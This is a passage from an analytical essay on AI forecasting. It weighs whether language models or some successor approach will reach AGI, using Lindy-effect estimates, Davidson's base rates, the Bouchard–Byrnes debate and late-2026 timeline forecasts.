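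One answer is that the notes can be very long, and can include the model's records of earlier work and the comments on its mistakes. Another is that companies regularly train new versions, and every copy gets the improvements at once. Neither is quite what Patel was asking for, because reading about a skill is different from having it, and a company that retrains a model for everyone won't teach it the habits of a single office.

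Patel has since become much more optimistic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists him among the people who shortened their forecasts after METR's report and says that he now expects superintelligence by 2030. He apparently doesn't think this gap will hold AI back for long. But the gap may still be large, and closing it might change the models enough for people to call the result a new approach.

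### Rules, surprises and the supply of text

Marcus's own argument is that a neural network learns from examples and may go wrong on cases unlike them, whereas a rule such as "add 2" works for any number, including ones nobody has tried. He cited a 2021 competition in NetHack, a computer game that generates a new dungeon every time, in which a program built entirely on symbols beat the best deep learning entry by about three to one.

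Language models can now use rules by writing programs and running them. A model that is unreliable at long multiplication can get the right answer every time by writing one line of code. Marcus can fairly call this a hybrid, as he does AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players by combining neural networks with an older method of searching through moves. But the language model's network controls when the rules are used and usually writes them too. The current approach uses symbolic rules as a tool, and there is little sign that they will replace it.

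The supply of training text is also finite. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that language models will use up the good public text written by humans between 2026 and 2032. Models can generate more text themselves, but it is still unclear how far gains in subjects where a computer can check the results carry over to subjects where it can't, such as legal strategy or fiction.

### What researchers think

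For a report published in March 2025, the AAAI asked AI researchers how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, and 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The 475 respondents, about two-thirds of them academics, were not a random sample.

The survey is good evidence that researchers doubted scaling alone would be enough, but it doesn't show how many of them expected the present approach to be overtaken. A person who expects AGI from today's networks plus one important new idea should answer "unlikely", and so should LeCun, who wants to replace language models altogether. Sceptics are therefore wrong to cite the figure, as they often do, as evidence that most experts consider language models a dead end. The respondents also answered before the mathematical results of 2026, and Todd found that AI experts had underestimated progress over the period that followed.

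RAND's report separates these views better. "Scaling maximalists" expect more computation and small improvements to be enough. "Paradigm shift advocates" think that deep learning is a sound foundation but needs something more, which might be a modest change of design or a radical one. Sarma and colleagues put both LeCun and Marcus in this group. "Economic skeptics" doubt that even very capable AI would change the economy quickly, which is close to Hanson's view. Some of the report's history needs care. Language models wrote most of the first draft, under the direction of people who checked the facts, and the report gives the cost of Cyc as roughly $500 million over a decade, although Liu's total for the whole project is $200 million.

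The disagreement about scaling can be divided into two questions, whether more computation will keep improving the models and whether the improvements will lead to general intelligence. In 2022, Marcus doubted both. The evidence since then has mostly contradicted him on the first. LeCun can accept that more computation will keep improving the models and still doubt that this will lead to general intelligence.

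Sarma and colleagues suggest watching training runs that cost $10 billion or more. Both sides expect the resulting models to score higher on standard tests, so the question is whether they can handle unfamiliar problems, reason about causes and finish long tasks. Results on open mathematical problems and METR's measurements of long software tasks already favor the optimists on unfamiliar problems and long tasks. There is much less evidence on reasoning about causes in the physical world, where LeCun's objection is strongest.

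The report also describes a stronger form of the objection, that current systems may be unable even to invent the approach that would replace them. People would then have to make the breakthrough, as they did with back-propagation and the transformer. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that models already help a great deal with research, but the findings don't distinguish between improving an existing kind of model and inventing a new kind.

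## How long a replacement would take

Many people conclude that if LeCun is right that language models can never reach general intelligence, then general intelligence must be far off. This also assumes that a new approach would take a long time to arrive, which the blogger Scott Alexander disputed in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026).

### Nine years or three

Alexander first asks how much of a replacement would have to be new. He lists the main steps toward today's models, including neural networks in the 1950s, deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017 and chatbots in 2022, and compares them to an evolutionary tree. LeCun objects to the transformer but would keep deep learning, and Marcus would combine deep learning with something else. Alexander expects AGI to use neural networks in any case, because the brain is one.

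To estimate the wait, he uses the Lindy effect, the idea that a technology's remaining life is proportional to its age. He gives no formula, but his numbers follow from a simple one. Suppose an approach has led for t years, and we are equally likely to be asking at any point in its lifetime. It will last at least x more years only if the t years so far are at most a fraction t/(t + x) of its whole lifetime, so

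chance of lasting at least x more years = t / (t + x)

This chance is one half when x = t, so the median wait equals the time the approach has already led. A 25% chance of replacement means a 75% chance of survival, which gives x = t/3.

| | Years so far | 25% chance of replacement within | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (from 2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years | 81 years |
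| Deep learning (from 2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years | 144 years |

Alexander concludes that even people who think AGI needs a new approach should give that approach a 25% chance of arriving in the next three to five years. Many people who believe in language models expect AGI about that soon. But by the same formula, transformers have a 25% chance of still leading in 2053, so a replacement could also take decades.

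### Applying the rule to support vector machines

*Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect* suggests testing the idea by making a new forecast every year for a technology that has since died out. Its example is the bathing machine, a covered wooden cart that people rolled down to the beach for bathers. SVMs allow a similar test because Boser and colleagues introduced them in 1992 and AlexNet displaced them in 2012, at least in computer vision.

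| Year of forecast | 25% chance of replacement by | 50% | 75% | Actual wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 1993 | 1994 | 1996 | 19 years |
| 1997 | 1999 | 2002 | 2012 | 15 years |
| 2002 | 2005 | 2012 | 2032 | 10 years |
| 2007 | 2012 | 2022 | 2052 | 5 years |
| 2011 | 2017 | 2030 | 2068 | 1 year |

The rule's median forecast was exactly right when made in 2002, halfway through the SVMs' 20 years. Forecasts made before then predicted a replacement too soon, and those made afterwards predicted it too late. In 2011, a year before AlexNet, the median was 2030.

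Any approach that has ended would produce the same pattern, because the actual date falls between the 25% and 75% points whenever the forecast is made during the middle half of the approach's lifetime, however long that lifetime was. The test therefore can't show that the rule suits AI particularly well. It does show that a single forecast is of little use, because nobody in 2002 could have known that SVMs were halfway through their lifetime.

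The estimate also depends on the starting date. SVMs took over much of machine learning only in the late 1990s. Someone who counted from 2000 would have predicted in 2007 that they would last until 2014, which is much closer to the truth than 2022. For language models, the median wait is four years if we count from the first popular chatbots in 2022, and about 70 years if we treat neural networks as one approach that began in the 1950s.

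By 2007, anyone could have predicted better than the rule by looking at SVMs' rivals, since convolutional networks were already better at reading digits. Language models have no such rival today, except perhaps in robotics. That is a reason to put the chance that they are replaced within three years below 25%, although a company could have a better method that it hasn't published.

### What happens after the replacement

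A more serious gap in Alexander's argument is that a new approach might not reach general intelligence either. If there is a 25% chance that one arrives within three years and a 50% chance that it is good enough to reach general intelligence, the chance of both is 12.5%, and people would still need time to develop it.

Alexander expects this development to be quick. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but companies spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the computers. Vision researchers switched to neural networks quickly after 2012, which supports his view. He also argues that if scaling stops working, companies will try the proposals they already have, and after a few months of confusion progress will continue at its old pace.

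That last step is doubtful, because a company can only switch to a successor if a good one already exists. When the market for expert systems collapsed around 1990, researchers had good statistical methods for speech but nothing that could take over most of the work companies had wanted expert systems to do.

### Davidson's base rates

Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, used a related method in a 2021 report to estimate when AGI itself would arrive. He treated each year since 1956, when AI research began as a field, as an attempt that had failed. He also needed a chance of success for the first year, before there were any failures to learn from. Partly by looking at how often research fields achieve ambitious goals, he settled on about 1 in 300. After n years of failure, the chance of success within the next m years is then

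m / (n + m + 299)

Without the 299, Davidson's formula would be Alexander's rule, with AGI in place of a new approach. The 299 has the same effect as adding 299 years of failure before 1956. For the 16 years from 2021 through 2036, the formula gives a probability of AGI of about 4%, compared with 20% without the 299.

Davidson also tried measuring attempts by the amount of research or computation instead of by years. Both were growing fast, so the coming years contained many more attempts than the same number of past years. His overall estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036.

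Unlike Alexander, Davidson did not need to decide when an approach began or which changes were big enough to count as new approaches. But he ignored how capable AI systems had become, because he wanted a starting point that people could adjust. Most of an estimate made now would come from that adjustment. At the end of 2026, the year-counting formula gives only a 2.6% chance of AGI in the ten years to 2036. That figure has fallen since 2021 because AGI has not arrived, even though AI has become far more capable.

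Alexander's alternative units are still useful. If AI doubles the pace of research, nine years of research at the old pace will take four and a half, and his three years will take 18 months. That assumes AI speeds up the search for new approaches as much as it speeds up improvements to the current one.

### From a few papers to AGI in seven years

In October 2025, Yarrow Bouchard posted *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* (Bouchard, 2025) on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. Bouchard put the chance of AGI within seven years at well under 0.1%, arguing that language models would not reach AGI, that nobody knew how long a better approach would take to discover, and that even one discovered soon would almost certainly need more than seven years to become a working AGI. Bouchard added that if AGI needs as much computation as the brain, estimated in the post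 as roughly that of one of the world's top three supercomputers, most researchers could not afford to test new ideas.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agreed that language models would not become AGI but objected to the seven-year figure. He asked readers to imagine themselves in 2018, when AI could not yet pass an eighth-grade science test, hearing about an approach that was little more than a paper or two. They are told that within seven years companies will spend hundreds of billions of dollars on it, and that it will pass PhD qualifying exams in every field and solve new problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. All of this happened, and Byrnes thought Bouchard would have called it extremely unlikely too.

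Bouchard replied that the example did not help, whether or not language models lead to AGI. If they do, seven years were not enough, and even optimists expected reaching AGI to take 9 to 14 years in total. If they don't, the example shows only that a lot can happen in seven years. Byrnes answered that he was asking for a reason to be nearly certain that seven years would not be enough, not trying to prove that they would be. He suggested starting from about even odds.

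Bouchard then called the estimate an intuition and gave a slower example, the roughly four decades between back-propagation in 1970 and AlexNet. LeCun had said in 2024 that his own plan would take at least a decade and probably much longer. Byrnes pointed out that Wilbur Wright once thought powered flight was 50 years away and achieved it two years later.

Much of this dispute is about when to start counting. Byrnes agreed that getting from an approach's first obscure paper to superintelligence takes far longer than seven years, but his claim was about the time after its last obscure paper, when other people begin to notice. Convolutional networks illustrate the difference. LeCun had one working 24 years before AlexNet won, but vision researchers adopted them within about two years of that win.

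Another commenter, titotal, doubted that today's software and expertise would help a different approach much, because people had optimized them for the current one. Byrnes conceded that some would be useless, but cited JAX, a programming tool for neural networks that people also use for other calculations.

Byrnes had the stronger argument, mainly because a probability of 0.1% leaves almost no room for surprises. He said he would not have bothered to reply if Bouchard had written "less than 20%". Three weeks later, *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (Bouchard, 2025) still put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 well below 1 in 1,000. The original post had suggested testing language models by asking for a new scientific discovery or theoretical insight, and noted that none had yet produced one. The mathematical results of 2026 met that test within a year.

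### Byrnes's sudden successor

Byrnes himself expects something more extreme than his example. He thinks a new approach could remain confined to obscure papers until superintelligence is almost here. He guesses that superintelligence will arrive in 5 to 25 years, and no more than two years after the first results that seem relevant to AGI.

His main evidence is the brain. The cortex, its outer layer, has much the same structure throughout, and he believes it uses one general learning method for vision, language, planning and science. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the human genome, so he thinks the method must be fairly simple. A company that found it might need only one gaming GPU to train a system with human-level ability.

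The approach could stay obscure for a long time because people would compare it with language models, which get much of their ability by imitating human writing. A system that learned as a brain does would have to start from scratch, as AlphaZero did when it learned Go by playing against itself. Few people would notice it until it could do something language models couldn't. By then, Byrnes argues, the hard part would be over, and the same method would take the system past human ability with little extra work.

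The main objections are:

- **A weaker version should come first.** Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, has long argued that before a technology transforms the world, somebody usually builds a slightly worse version that is already valuable. Byrnes concedes that sudden jumps are rare in technologies with huge profits at stake. His counterexamples include Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases.
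- **The brain may not be simple.** A short genome can produce a complicated brain, and neuroscientists have searched for its learning method for decades.
- **A gaming GPU looks far too small.** The brain has about 100 trillion connections. Storing one byte for each would take thousands of times the memory of a gaming GPU, though a computer might not need to copy every connection.
- **New designs have gained little.** Researchers have built several alternatives to the transformer that match it without doing much better, which suggests that scale matters more than the design. Byrnes can reply that these alternatives are too similar to the transformer to tell us much.

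AlexNet surprised most vision researchers, but anyone who had followed neural networks' success at reading checks and recognizing speech had plenty of warning. In Byrnes's scenario, the successor to the current approach arrives with much less warning, and neither expert systems nor support vector machines lost their lead that way. His scenario is possible, but judging by this history, a successor will more likely spend years proving useful at some narrow job before most people take it seriously.

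### Forecasts from November 2026

The best-known recent forecasts are based more on measurements of how much AI already helps AI research than on history. They could be right even if another approach replaces today's language models, because an AI that could do research could also look for that approach.

| Forecaster | Forecast in November 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers, likely in 2027 | METR's findings at Anthropic |
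| Dwarkesh Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 | Progress in mathematics and signs of faster AI research |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation, median 2040 | Doubt that better software alone can drive an explosion |

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Its forecasts have moved a lot in a year. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only a slight further change.

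METR's report came out on November 5. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from it that help from AI had sped progress up to 1.7 times its historical rate. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by then. They all now expect AI to match the best human AI researchers in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

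They reached these dates in several ways. Simple extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, and their full model, restricted to the runs that matched METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the methods depend on the same report and others use Anthropic's own figures. The group has also overestimated the speed of progress before. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75%.

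Early in 2026 Patel, who had raised the objection about learning on the job, still thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he cites METR's report and Anthropic's statement that its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

Patel's main argument is an analogy with mathematics, where AI is especially good at well-defined problems that yield to persistence and to combining known ideas. Mathematicians also want new concepts and theories, but an AI company mostly wants a method that works, whether or not anyone understands why. Patel uses the transformer as an example. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, told him that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier, because they already knew about attention, its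 central mechanism. If so, an AI that is good at combining known ideas might find the next approach.

*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) discusses Cindy Wu's comment that the hard part is defining what to measure. An AI can improve a test score without becoming more useful. Patel answers that some tests work for any approach, such as how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a system trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity. ImageNet supports both views, because it worked as a test for completely different methods but took years to build.

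Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. They disagree mainly about whether AI could keep improving itself very quickly with a fixed supply of computers and real-world data. Kokotajlo expects faster research to remove weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of data. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to be confident that the gains would continue for long enough.

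The history of neural networks partly supports Erdil, since many of the ideas in AlexNet were decades old before there were fast enough chips and enough labeled images to make them work. It also partly supports Kokotajlo, because AI companies now have far more computing power than anyone had in 2012, so a lack of it would not delay a better method. Even Erdil's median of 2040 leaves time for a change of approach, since by Alexander's rule transformers have a 61% chance of losing their lead by then.
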